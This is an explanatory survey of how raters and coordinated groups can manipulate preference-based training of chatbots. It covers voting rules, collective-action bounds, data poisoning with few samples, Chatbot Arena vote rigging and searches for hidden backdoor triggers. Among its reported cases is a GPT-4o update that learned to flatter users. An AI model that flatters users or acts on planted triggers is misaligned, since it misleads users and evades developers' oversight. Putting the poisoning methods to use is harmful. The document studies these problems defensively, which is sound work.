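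Suppose that five raters compare four answers: a blunt one, a gentle one, a long-winded one and one in verse. Three raters rank them in that order. The other two rank the gentle one first, then the long-winded one, the blunt one and the one in verse. Each rater gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it, so the highest possible score is 15.

| Answer | Everyone honest | One blunt supporter lies | Everyone lies |
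|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Gentle | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Long-winded | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Verse | 0 | 1 | 5 |

With honest votes, the gentle answer wins by one point. A rater who prefers the blunt answer can't help it more in its comparison with the gentle one, because she already votes for it there. But she can misreport by voting for the long-winded answer and the verse over the gentle one, which lowers the gentle answer's score by two points and makes the blunt answer win.

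She reversed two preferences rather than exaggerating them. Raters in this model already choose with perfect consistency, so they can't overstate one preference without reversing another. Her influence also depends on her share of the votes. With a thousand times as many raters of each kind, the gentle answer would lead by 1,000 points, and 501 people would have to tell the same lie to change the result.

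The cap on her influence follows from a formula in the same work. An answer's Borda count is the average, over raters, of the share of all answers that each rater ranks below it. Each rater contributes a number between 0 and 1, so one of $n$ raters can move the average by at most $1/n$, however strongly she feels or claims to feel. The same cap can hurt honest people with strong needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although the information matters a lot to the minority who need it.

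Whether a rater gains by lying also depends on how hard the developers push the model towards the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse pooled training for a model that chooses between two answers at a time, picking each with a probability that matches its score. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, and the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, it affects every rater, on average, as it would if it followed a randomly drawn rater on each question. A rater then gains nothing by lying, because her labels matter only when she is drawn, and in that case she wants the model to follow her real preference.

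Exaggeration does benefit a rater if honest raters are inconsistent. If a rater who mildly prefers blunt answers picks them every time, the probability that a model of this kind answers bluntly rises by as much as she raises their share of the votes. With the small $\tau$ of the earlier RLHF formula, the model strongly favours the top-scoring answer, so a rater can gain by lying if that moves her preferred answer ahead of a rival. An and Du list manipulation under Borda-style training among their open problems.

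### Resistance to attackers without truthfulness

Engineers who worry about sabotage often replace the average with a more robust summary. One popular choice is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported points. Each voter in effect pulls the result towards the point she reports with the same force, however far away it is, whereas with an average, the pull grows with distance.

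Earlier work had shown that a minority of colluding voters cannot move the geometric median arbitrarily far. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) study how much one voter can gain by lying if she wants the result as close as possible to her target $t$. They call a rule $\alpha$-strategyproof if the distance from the result to $t$ when she is honest is at most $1+\alpha$ times the distance when she lies. In a simple example, the honest distance is nearly 1.15 times the distance when she lies. Their main negative result is that the geometric median is not $\alpha$-strategyproof in general for any $\alpha$, however large.

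A rater can gain by misreporting because the result is easier to shift on divisive questions than on settled ones. Suppose raters disagree widely about length but almost agree about politeness. The result is then easy to shift on length, where the others' opposing pulls nearly cancel, and hard to shift on politeness. A rater who wants longer and politer answers wastes part of her pull on politeness if she reports honestly. She does better by reporting a point that differs from the others mainly on length. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which every voter learns to do this and the vote comes to reflect only the most polarised question.

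They also find some reassurance. With many voters whose reports come from a smooth distribution, the possible gain has a limit that depends on how lopsided opinions are. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio between the stiffest direction, in which the result is hardest to shift, and the easiest. If $\Lambda$ is 1, lying gains nothing in the limit. Otherwise the guaranteed limit on the ratio of honest to dishonest distance is at least

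$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}},$$

which is 1.25 when $\Lambda$ is 4 and about 5 when it is 100. Even a fivefold gain may be small in absolute terms. The set of results that one voter can bring about shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters, so only someone whose target is already very near the result can cut her distance by a large factor.

Taking the median of each feature separately protects better against lies, but it can produce results that nobody wants. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three voters who each want the whole budget for a different project. The median for each project is zero, so none gets any money, whereas the geometric median gives each a third.

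Resistance to attackers and truthfulness are therefore different properties. The geometric median resists a hostile minority, but raters can sometimes gain by lying. A dictatorship is strategyproof, but a hostile dictator can choose any outcome he likes. Strategyproofness removes a saboteur's reason to disguise what he wants, but it doesn't by itself limit the damage he can do.

### The limits that self-interest sets

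A self-interested rater can always tell the truth, so she has no reason to tell a lie that she expects to leave her worse off than the truth would. That rules out much of what the poisoners in the experiments did, such as teaching a model to produce gibberish, which would only make her own chatbot worse. She also wouldn't knowingly push the model past what she wants. If she wants it slightly blunter, she has no reason to make it rude.

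The protection depends on what the rater can foresee. In the last column of the Borda table, the three raters who favor the blunt answer rank the gentle one last, and the two who favor the gentle answer rank the blunt one last. The long-winded answer wins, although all five raters like it less than the gentle answer, which would have won with honest votes.

Self-interest also puts no limit on how much harm a rater will do to others for a small gain. Ada would take 0.01 for herself even if ten other people each lost about 1, and the proof works with any positive gain, however small. If she is purely selfish, only the cap on her influence protects them.

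But lying takes effort to gather information and risks exposure, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out. Ada has to know that nobody cares about semicolons, that answers full of them contain jokes, and that the two totals will be almost equal. Few people would go to that trouble for a faint joke. The blunt supporter in the Borda vote needs to know which rival is the main threat. A rater who picks her favourite style every time needs no information, and under pooled ratings her gain shrinks with her share of the votes. Developers can also try to make lying not worth the effort by limiting how much any one person can change, which is how differential privacy can lead to approximate incentive compatibility.

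## How much does it matter whether people act together?

One self-interested rater gains little by exaggerating when thousands of others rate the same behaviour. Developers, however, have to reckon with everyone who exaggerates, and the combined effect depends on how many there are and whether they push the same way. Four cases differ in this respect:

- one person with one account
- one person with many accounts
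- an organised group that follows an agreed rule
- many people who exaggerate in the same direction without any agreement

The poisoning experiments resemble an organised group of raters, even though they involve a single attacker. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, one team wrote all 250 documents with the same trigger and target behaviour, so the samples were fully coordinated, whereas raters who vote as they please may disagree about everything.

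### One person with many accounts

If developers set no limit on votes per account, extra accounts add nothing, because one account can cast all the votes. Extra accounts matter once developers limit what each account can do. Suppose that 960 raters set a model's bluntness on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, and that their reports average 5. Another person who reports 10 from one account moves the mean to about 5.005, but if she does so from forty accounts, she moves it to 5.2.

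Taking the median of raters' reports is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting her preference, but it is not false-name-proof, because a rater can still gain by opening extra accounts. Suppose 960 reports are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a rater wants the result to be 7. With one account, she gets the same median whether she reports 7 or 10. With forty accounts, she can move the median to about 5.2 by honestly reporting 7 from each.

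These figures are arithmetic about simple rules. A limited search found no experiment in which one person steers a language model through many accounts.

### A bound for organised groups

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups that agree on a common rule for changing their own data. They had in mind gig workers and other users of online platforms, who might want a firm's software to treat them better. In their model, everyone supplies one data point, such as a résumé with a label for the person's occupation. A fraction $\alpha$ of the people join the group, and the firm trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, on the mixture

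$$P=\alpha P^{*}+(1-\alpha)P_0,$$

where $P_0$ is the data people would ordinarily supply and $P^{*}$ is the group's altered data. Because everyone supplies one data point, a saboteur with 250 documents counts in this model as a perfectly disciplined group of 250.

Each member adds a *signal* to her input, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attaches the label that the group wants. The group's success $S(\alpha)$ is the probability that the finished classifier gives this label to a new input once someone has added the signal. For a classifier that always picks the most common label in its training data for a given input, Hardt and colleagues' result is

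$$S(\alpha)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

The fraction $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the number of other people for each member of the group. The share of other people's data that already carries the signal is $\xi$, which is smaller when the signal is rarer. $\Delta$ measures how strongly other people's labels conflict with the group's on inputs that carry the signal. It is the largest gap, across those inputs, between the share of other people's most common label and the share of the label the group wants. If 70% of them give one label to an input and 30% give the group's label, the gap for that input is 0.4. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the wider field, gives a simpler version without $\Delta$, which amounts to assuming the largest possible gap of 1.

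The bound comes from counting votes. For a particular input $x$ with the signal, the group supplies a share $\alpha P^{*}(x)$ of the training data, and other people's lead against it is at most $(1-\alpha)\Delta P_0(x)$. The group can lose only where its own share is no larger than that lead, so on every input it loses,

$$P^{*}(x)\le\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,P_0(x).$$

Adding up the left side over all the lost inputs gives the failure rate. The right side adds up to at most $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\Delta\xi$, because such inputs make up only a share $\xi$ of other people's data.

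### A rare signal and a common one

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of users, so there are 999 other people for each member, and assume the worst case of $\Delta=1$. If the signal is a nonsense phrase found in one in a million of the other people's data points, the guaranteed success rate is $1-999\times0.000001$, or about 99.9%. If the signal is the word "please", found in one in ten of those data points, the formula gives $1-999\times0.1=-98.9$. A success rate can't be below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. With $\Delta=1$, the guarantee disappears once the signal is about as common in other people's data as the group is in the population.

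An empty guarantee doesn't prove that the group will fail. But the group does fail in the simplest case, where "please" is the only feature the classifier uses. The group supplies 0.1% of the data and others supply about 10% with the opposite label, so the group is outnumbered by about a hundred to one.

If other people's data never contain the signal, $\xi$ is zero and the bound guarantees complete success for a group of any size. This agrees with the finding that poisoning pretraining takes a nearly constant number of documents, except that a real network needs some minimum number to learn the pattern. Hardt and colleagues cite Manoj and Blum (2021), who proved that a fixed number of points can plant a backdoor in two-class problems if the model can memorise enough unusual examples.

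A preference for blunt answers is the opposite extreme because it applies to nearly every prompt, so $\xi$ is close to 1. If honest raters prefer gentle answers by 70% to 30%, $\Delta$ is 0.4, and the bound is positive only when the group supplies more than about 28.6% of the votes. That is 4,000 of 14,000 votes, which matches the earlier example, where adding 4,000 votes to 10,000 honest ones produced an even split. Hardt and colleagues proved the formula for classifiers, so applying it to chatbots is an analogy.

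Raters also have less choice of signal than the groups in this model. A paid labeller can't make $\xi$ small by inventing a signal. A group of chat users could put the same odd phrase in their messages, but then only messages with that phrase would get the behaviour they wanted.

### Fewer than a hundred résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag résumés with ten kinds of IT skill. When members of a group planted a token in the text and also changed the label, fewer than 100 altered résumés gave a nearly perfect success rate. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. The token's position hardly mattered as long as the token appeared nowhere else in the data.

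In one test that bears directly on contested behaviour, the researchers replaced some of the data's labels with random ones. This weakened the evidence that competed with the group's signal, and the group then needed fewer members. So opposition in other people's data had been holding the group back, as the formula predicts.

### Members who make mistakes

A saboteur working alone can make every sample follow the same rule, but in a group some members will misunderstand the instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with 20,000 training résumés and members who made mistakes. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words and label the résumé "Software Developer". Some inserted the wrong character or put the right one in arbitrary places, and in some runs their labels were random as well.

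Mistakes in both the character and the label cut the success rate of a 0.5% group from nearly 100% to below 60%. A 0.25% group in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than a 0.5% group in which 40% did, even though the smaller group had fewer correctly altered résumés (about 45, against about 60). The larger group's faulty résumés must therefore have done harm, probably because their random labels taught the model that a résumé with an odd character could belong to any occupation. Groups of 0.5% and above lost little when members got the character wrong but attached the intended label.

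Mistakes in carrying out a plan should matter less to raters who exaggerate a taste than to raters who plant a trigger. Raters who exaggerate have no secret trigger to get wrong, and one who wants blunter answers still pushes the model that way if she remembers to vote for them only half the time. No experiment here tests this difference. If it is real, groups that plant triggers depend much more on good organisation than groups that want a general change.

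### Groups that help or hinder one another

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) ran the résumé experiment with two groups at once. In some runs, groups that had each succeeded almost every time on their own succeeded only about 25% of the time when both were active. Groups that used the same character to promote different occupations interfered with each other. So did two groups with different characters and different occupations, because the language model converted both characters into the same token, which made the two signals indistinguishable. Two groups that used different characters to promote the same occupation lost little or nothing.

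The same researchers ran a second experiment that looks more like exaggeration, because it had no trigger. From a public set of 100,000 film ratings, they formed groups of 10, 20 or 50 users, who changed their ratings of chosen films to the highest or lowest score. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other. A group that promoted films and a group that demoted others interfered with each other, even though the researchers had built the groups around clusters of users with very different tastes. Each group had its own films, so the result doesn't show directly that opposite votes on one film cancel. The recommender was also a much simpler model than a chatbot.

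Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended Hardt and colleagues' formula to several groups. For a classifier that always picks the most common label, the presence of rivals subtracts a further amount from a group's guaranteed success:

$$\omega\cdot\frac{R}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the group's share of the population, $R$ is the combined share of the groups that want a different label, and $\omega$ is an upper bound on the share of any other group's altered data that carries this group's signal. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population and uses a signal that ordinary users never produce. With no rivals, its success is guaranteed. If a rival group of the same size wants a different label, and 20% of the rival's altered data carries the signal, the guaranteed success rate falls to 80%. If the rival is three times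 as large, the rate falls to 40%. A group that wants the same label does not lower the rate.

A later version, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, also counts the help that groups can give one another. Leaving out terms for sampling error and for imperfect classifiers, group $c$ wins a particular input with its signal if

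$$\alpha_c\,p_c\;>\;\sum_{d\neq c}\alpha_d\,\Delta_{c\to d}+\alpha_0\,\Delta_{c,0}.$$

The left side is the group's share of the population times the share of its data that consists of this input. $\Delta_{c\to d}$ on the right is the margin by which group $d$'s data favour some other label on the same input, and the last term is the same margin for people who belong to no group. If group $d$ favours the label that group $c$ wants, its margin is negative, which makes it easier for group $c$ to win. The bounds held when the researchers tested them on classifiers trained with altered synthetic data and altered US Census data.

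Under the inequality, two groups that have never been in contact help each other as much as two branches of one organisation that submitted the same data, because training depends only on the data. But the theory assumes that a group's data looked like everyone else's before its members altered it, which is unlikely for people who share a taste. Battiloro and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to how much the group's original data differed from everyone else's.

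### What organisers can add

A group that pools its information can choose its tactics better. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) shows how members can use their pooled data to estimate, before they change anything, how well a plan will succeed. In their analysis, the group must reach a certain size to succeed on each altered input. That size depends on how often the input appears in the group's data and how strongly outsiders' data favour another label, so the group's guaranteed success rises in steps as it grows.

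The accuracy of a group's estimates depends on how many members it has, not on their share of the population. The standard error term in the analysis is $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2k}$ for $k$ data points and an accepted risk $\delta$ of being wrong. With a 5% risk, 100 members can estimate a simple proportion to within about 12 percentage points, and 10,000 members to within about 1.2. A group making up 0.1% of users has 100 members on a platform with 100,000 users and 10,000 members on one with 10 million. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action, and experiments on synthetic data support this.

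*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a less artificial case, an experiment with a large model that suggests songs to continue listeners' playlists. Putting one song into randomly chosen playlists in the training data made the model recommend that song more often, while changing a single playlist had little effect. Participants could plan the insertions using public data collected from the web. A song that few people play resembles the rare company comparisons and rare topics of the earlier experiments, because little in other people's data counteracts it.

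Organised groups also face a problem that *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to the economist Mancur Olson. Each member bears the burden of taking part, but people who do nothing also benefit, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. A freelancer who relabels her résumé, for example, risks losing jobs. Raters who exaggerate are less tempted to leave it to others, because a false thumbs-down takes no more effort than an honest one. A rater doesn't need to trust anyone else to do the same, and she may vote that way out of annoyance without expecting to change the model.

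### The same exaggeration without a plan

Suppose 1,000 raters set a model's level of caution on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developers take the mean. Four hundred want 4 and six hundred want 5. With honest reports, the mean is 4.6. If one of the 400 reports 0 instead of 4, she lowers the mean by 0.004. If all 400 independently do the same, they lower it by 1.6, to 3.0.

| Who exaggerates | Reports | Mean |
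|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 400 report 4, 600 report 5 | 4.6 |
| Only those who want less caution | 400 report 0, 600 report 5 | 3.0 |
| Both sides | 400 report 0, 600 report 10 | 6.0 |

The 400 have also overshot, since a mean of 3.0 is further from the 4 they wanted than the honest mean of 4.6. An organiser could have told them all to report 2.5, which would have put the mean at exactly 4. Without an agreement, each sees that her own report hardly affects the mean, so she has no reason to hold back. When the 600 exaggerate too, the two sides partly cancel, but the mean is still 1.4 points above the honest one because the 600 are more numerous and had more room on the scale to exaggerate. The median would have been 5 in the first two rows and 10 in the third, though the 600 would have had no reason to exaggerate if the median were used.

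There is some evidence that raters' influence on language models can add up without coordination. Wang and colleagues' random label flips made the model's answers longer, and raters who all like long answers could produce much the same flips without seeing one another's. Planning added to the effect, since flips chosen with a view of the whole dataset had roughly twice the effect of random ones. However, an experimenter made the false labels, rather than raters acting on their own tastes, and they made up 5% of a large dataset.

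The simulated chatbot users who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour hadn't coordinated either. They succeeded because the model could tell them apart from other users, which doesn't help raters who want to change how the model treats everyone.

The idea that people exaggerating in opposite directions cancel out in a chatbot's ratings is still an inference from the arithmetic of averages and from rival groups in classifiers and film recommendations. Cancelling also requires real opposition. People exaggerate on both sides of politics, but those who care about an irritating habit, such as needless warnings, may nearly all want the same thing, while everyone else rates the answers on other grounds and pushes back only weakly.

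In that case, a developer who looks for a conspiracy will find no shared instructions, linked accounts or odd phrases repeated across conversations. Each of the 400 raters moved the mean by 0.004, well below the 0.01 that the scale allows one person among 1,000. A limit on individual influence must be much tighter to also contain the combined effect of hundreds of people who happen to push the same way.

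## How often do ordinary raters exaggerate, and can it be detected?

When raters exaggerate in the same direction without coordinating, their combined effect depends on how many of them do it. None of the studies discussed here measures how often people misreport their preferences to an AI model. The evidence comes from related cases, such as hostile chatbot users and tactical voters in elections.

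### Hostile users and their ratings

In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and say what was wrong with a message they disliked. Xu, Ju and colleagues (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they describe as relatively arbitrary. About 60,000 conversations (26%) were adversarial by this definition. Some of these users were testing the chatbot's limits, and others were abusive.

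People who abuse a chatbot might also lie in their ratings. To check, the researchers sampled the chatbot's messages, had three crowdworkers judge each one, and used the majority verdict. The table shows the share of messages judged good.

| User's reaction to the message | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 54.4% | 48.2% |
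| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Even in adversarial conversations, the crowdworkers approved of liked messages more often than of unrated ones, and of disliked messages much less often. Xu and colleagues suggest that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine. Users who disagreed with the crowdworkers weren't necessarily lying. In standard conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 44% of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate, and many of those users presumably had a different view.

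The researchers also tried to filter out careless and malicious users by removing anyone whose ratings disagreed too often with the predictions of a model trained on other ratings. A reward model trained on the remaining ratings judged 82.0% of test messages correctly, compared with 80.7% without the filter and 88.8% for one trained on crowdworkers' ratings. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages, so part of the crowdworker-trained model's advantage may reflect a difference in taste between crowdworkers and users.

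Removing liars helps much more when their lies contradict a known truth. In simulations for *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), half the contributors were trolls who swapped the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The trolls raised the trained classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%, and removing all of them lowered it to 8%. There is no such truth about how blunt an answer should be, so a filter based on disagreement would remove people with unusual tastes as readily as liars.

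### The minority who rate

Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users rated anything, and users rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, and just over half of that group said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are probably far too high for users in general, because the researchers sought people who gave feedback. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and daily users were more likely than others to use the buttons.

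Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had also written comments why they did so. The most common main reasons were to contribute to the development of AI and to comment on their own use of the chatbot. Neither reason suggests strategic misreporting, although people may not admit to it. The question did not cover respondents who only clicked thumbs up or down.

Since people choose which answers to rate, honest ratings can look like exaggerated ones. Suppose a user reads ten answers that contain warnings. Three of the warnings annoy her, so she gives those answers a thumbs-down. She doesn't mind the other seven and doesn't rate them. Her record is three thumbs-downs and no thumbs-ups, the same as that of someone who hates every warning but rarely rates answers.

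Sincere feedback can also be purely personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints that people had typed during real conversations with chatbots and used an AI model to sort them. The model classed only 47.9% as containing something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. In one example of personal feedback, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If developers train a shared model on such feedback, that user's honest request influences the recipes other people get.

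### Votes on model leaderboards

Researchers have studied dishonest votes about AI models most closely on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley–Terry scores, much as developers do when they train a reward model, but it uses the scores to rank the models rather than to shape their behaviour.

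Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds of dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving the second-place model to first would take 696 votes, and moving the fifth-place model to first would take 3,127. The simulated attacker votes only when the target model appears, and the site chooses models at random, so casting 3,127 votes would take about 206,000 prompts.

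These numbers look like the poisoning results, in which a few hundred samples outweigh a huge dataset, but the 696 votes would be about 3.5% of the roughly 20,000 votes involving the second-placed model. A ranking also exaggerates small changes, because a tiny shift in score can swap two models that are almost tied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that deleting 0.003% of the ratings was enough to displace the top model on one platform, according to The Decoder.

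Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested dishonest voting on a public set of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Adding fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total, was enough to lift a model by two or three places. With up to 10,000 added votes, the largest rise was 20 places. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) similarly reports that 10% dishonest votes moved each of three models by more than four places.

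Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of manipulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Leaderboard votes resemble ordinary ratings in that models compete for every vote, as blunt and gentle answers do, and the votes contain no trigger. The result therefore supports the earlier calculation that a fixed number of votes has less influence as relevant honest votes accumulate.

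All of these attacks were simulations, so they show what dishonest votes could do but not how many people cast them. Chatbot Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no real attempt. The likely attackers would also have stronger motives than ordinary raters. A company can gain customers and investors if its model climbs the ranking, while a rater who wants shorter answers would get only slightly shorter ones.

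Fleisig and colleagues describe a strategy that involves no lying. A supporter of one model asks only the kinds of question that model answers best, then votes sincerely. This moves the ranking, but a test for false votes would not detect it.

### Flattery without a strategy

Honest ratings probably helped make ChatGPT worse in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal,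 which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes.

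Nothing in this account suggests that the raters planned to sway the model. Someone who enjoys a compliment and clicks thumbs-up is reporting her preference truthfully. If enough people do this, the model learns to flatter users, including those who would rather have criticism.

Users noticed the flattery within days, but OpenAI's tests before release had missed it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Developers can miss even an obvious change in everyday behaviour if they don't measure it or if the people they ask enjoy it.

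### Tactical voters in Germany

Political scientists have tried to measure how often voters misreport their preferences, which is similarly difficult because nobody can observe a voter's true ranking of the candidates. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, used the fact that Germans cast two votes, one for a party and one for a local candidate. A vote for a candidate who can't win the district is wasted, but a vote for that candidate's party usually still counts.

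Spenkuch estimated that about 35% of voters abandon their favourite candidate when she is out of contention. The estimate comes from comparing support for hopeless candidates with support for their parties. The two would rise in step if every voter were sincere, and hopeless candidates would get no votes if every voter were tactical, so the slope of the relationship gives the share of sincere voters. This method assumes that a vote for a party reflects the voter's opinion of its candidate, which is only roughly true.

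In *Please don't vote for me*, Spenkuch also reports signs of strategic voting in a 2005 by-election. One district voted after the others because a candidate had died, and a flaw in the electoral system meant that a party could gain seats by receiving fewer votes. He later found, in *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018), that neither a purely strategic theory nor a theory of voters who simply enjoy supporting their favourite could explain the main patterns in German voting.

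The 35% figure is weak evidence of how many raters exaggerate. *The Many Faces of Strategic Voting* gives the classic definition of strategic voting as choosing one's second preference, when the first has no chance, to stop one's least preferred option from winning. Such a voter hides her favourite rather than overstating her support for it, as an exaggerating rater does. Voters can also learn from polls who is in contention, whereas a chatbot user knows almost nothing about other people's ratings.

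In a voting experiment, Meffert et al. (2011) found that few people voted strategically and that other factors explained most insincere votes. Raters may exaggerate more often than voters vote strategically, because clicking thumbs-down takes no knowledge of anyone else's choice. Or they may do it less often, because few of them think about how their clicks affect a future model. The election studies don't settle which is more likely.

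### Searching a model for a hidden trigger

Exaggerated ratings are hard to detect because they look sincere, even though their effect shows in the model's everyday behaviour. A backdoor can be detectable in the training data, but the finished model seems normal until the trigger appears.

An auditor who can't see the training data has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test how well this works. The planted behaviours included answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous messages as safe and writing negatively about a particular person. The auditor in the test knows which behaviour to look for and has full access to the model, but doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy for comparison.

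The most successful method was a simple search that inserted each of about 24,000 randomly chosen tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17. Three other methods, which use the model's gradients to construct a suspicious phrase, never found the trigger.

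The researchers had added the planted trigger to the successful search's list of candidates, an advantage a real auditor would lack. Even when the trigger ranked first, this was sometimes weak evidence. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also produced the bad behaviour. In another case, the trigger ranked 345th because many other tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false leads by measuring how each token changed the link between the input and the model's parameters, but they conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

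They also looked for side effects. The poisoned models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the scores of clean models with otherwise identical training, but their scores on a truthfulness test differed by up to 10%. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the truthfulness score, and backdoors that planted negative opinions raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors could treat such a shift as a warning, but their own auditor can't detect one because it has no clean model for comparison.

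Most of these models were trained on data with 10% of samples poisoned, far more than in the pretraining experiments, so the results may not apply to a backdoor planted with 250 documents. Developers can't rely on clean data to dilute a backdoor instead, since it sometimes strengthens one.

### Why the answers alone cannot expose a lie

A better search might find more triggers, but no analysis of a rater's answers can reliably tell exaggeration from strong feeling. One rater's true lead for blunt answers is only 1, but she chooses them 100 times out of 100. An honest person with the same mild preference would do that about 2 times in 100 trillion ($0.731^{100}$), but an honest person with a lead of 5 would do it about half the time ($0.9933^{100}\approx0.51$).

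The record therefore rules out honest mildness, but the developers still have to decide between an honest enthusiast and a mild person who answers as an enthusiast would. Let $D$ be the record of answers. By Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two explanations,

$$\frac{P(\text{enthusiast}\mid D)}{P(\text{pretender}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{enthusiast})}{P(\text{pretender})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{enthusiast})}{P(D\mid\text{pretender})}.$$

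If the pretender exactly copies the enthusiast's way of answering, the last fraction equals 1 whatever the record contains. The answers then leave the odds unchanged, however many comparisons the rater makes.

Statisticians call this an *identification problem* because two different explanations predict exactly the same data, so even unlimited data can't separate them. Suppose that 50 raters love blunt answers and another 50 only pretend to, and that all 100 have the same kind of record. If the developers discount everyone who looks extreme, they will discount one honest rater for every dishonest one.

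The problem arises only when someone else could sincerely give the same answers. A person who gives contradictory answers, or who votes from forty accounts that share a payment card, leaves other evidence. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that leaderboards look for voters whose every vote helps the same model, because honest votes should have mixed effects. That might expose voters hired by a company, but a loyal fan of one model might look much the same.

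### What extra information could add

Asking raters the same question twice can show whether they are consistent and pick out people who click at random, but it can't distinguish exaggerators from true enthusiasts. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest rater with a lead of 1 would give the same answer both times only about 61% of the time. A person who always votes for the blunt answer would be perfectly consistent, whether they are exaggerating or really do strongly prefer it.

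Developers could limit how often raters can make strong claims. They might give each rater twenty votes a month that count five times as much as ordinary ones. A rater who uses them all to punish warnings has none left to encourage jokes, so she has a reason to use them on what matters most to her. Her choices would show the relative strength of her own preferences, but not whether she cares more about warnings than another rater does, since both have the same twenty votes.

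Behaviour can also contradict a report. If the flatmate who asks for 25 degrees opens the window whenever the room reaches 22, the others learn that he wants it cooler than he said. A developer could check whether a user who gives every warning a thumbs-down also stops reading at the warning, asks for a new answer or leaves. This evidence is ambiguous, because a person may sincerely hate warnings and still copy an answer that contains one because the rest is useful. Collecting it would also require the company to watch its users more closely.

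An AI judge that checks whether complaints are justified would not be a reliable substitute. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model revise faulty answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. They picked the cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault. A strong AI judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of these cases for one revising model and 54% for another. The study identified corrected answers with automated checks, which agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, so the percentages are rough. Still, a developer who trusted such a judge could discard honest complaints along with exaggerated ones.

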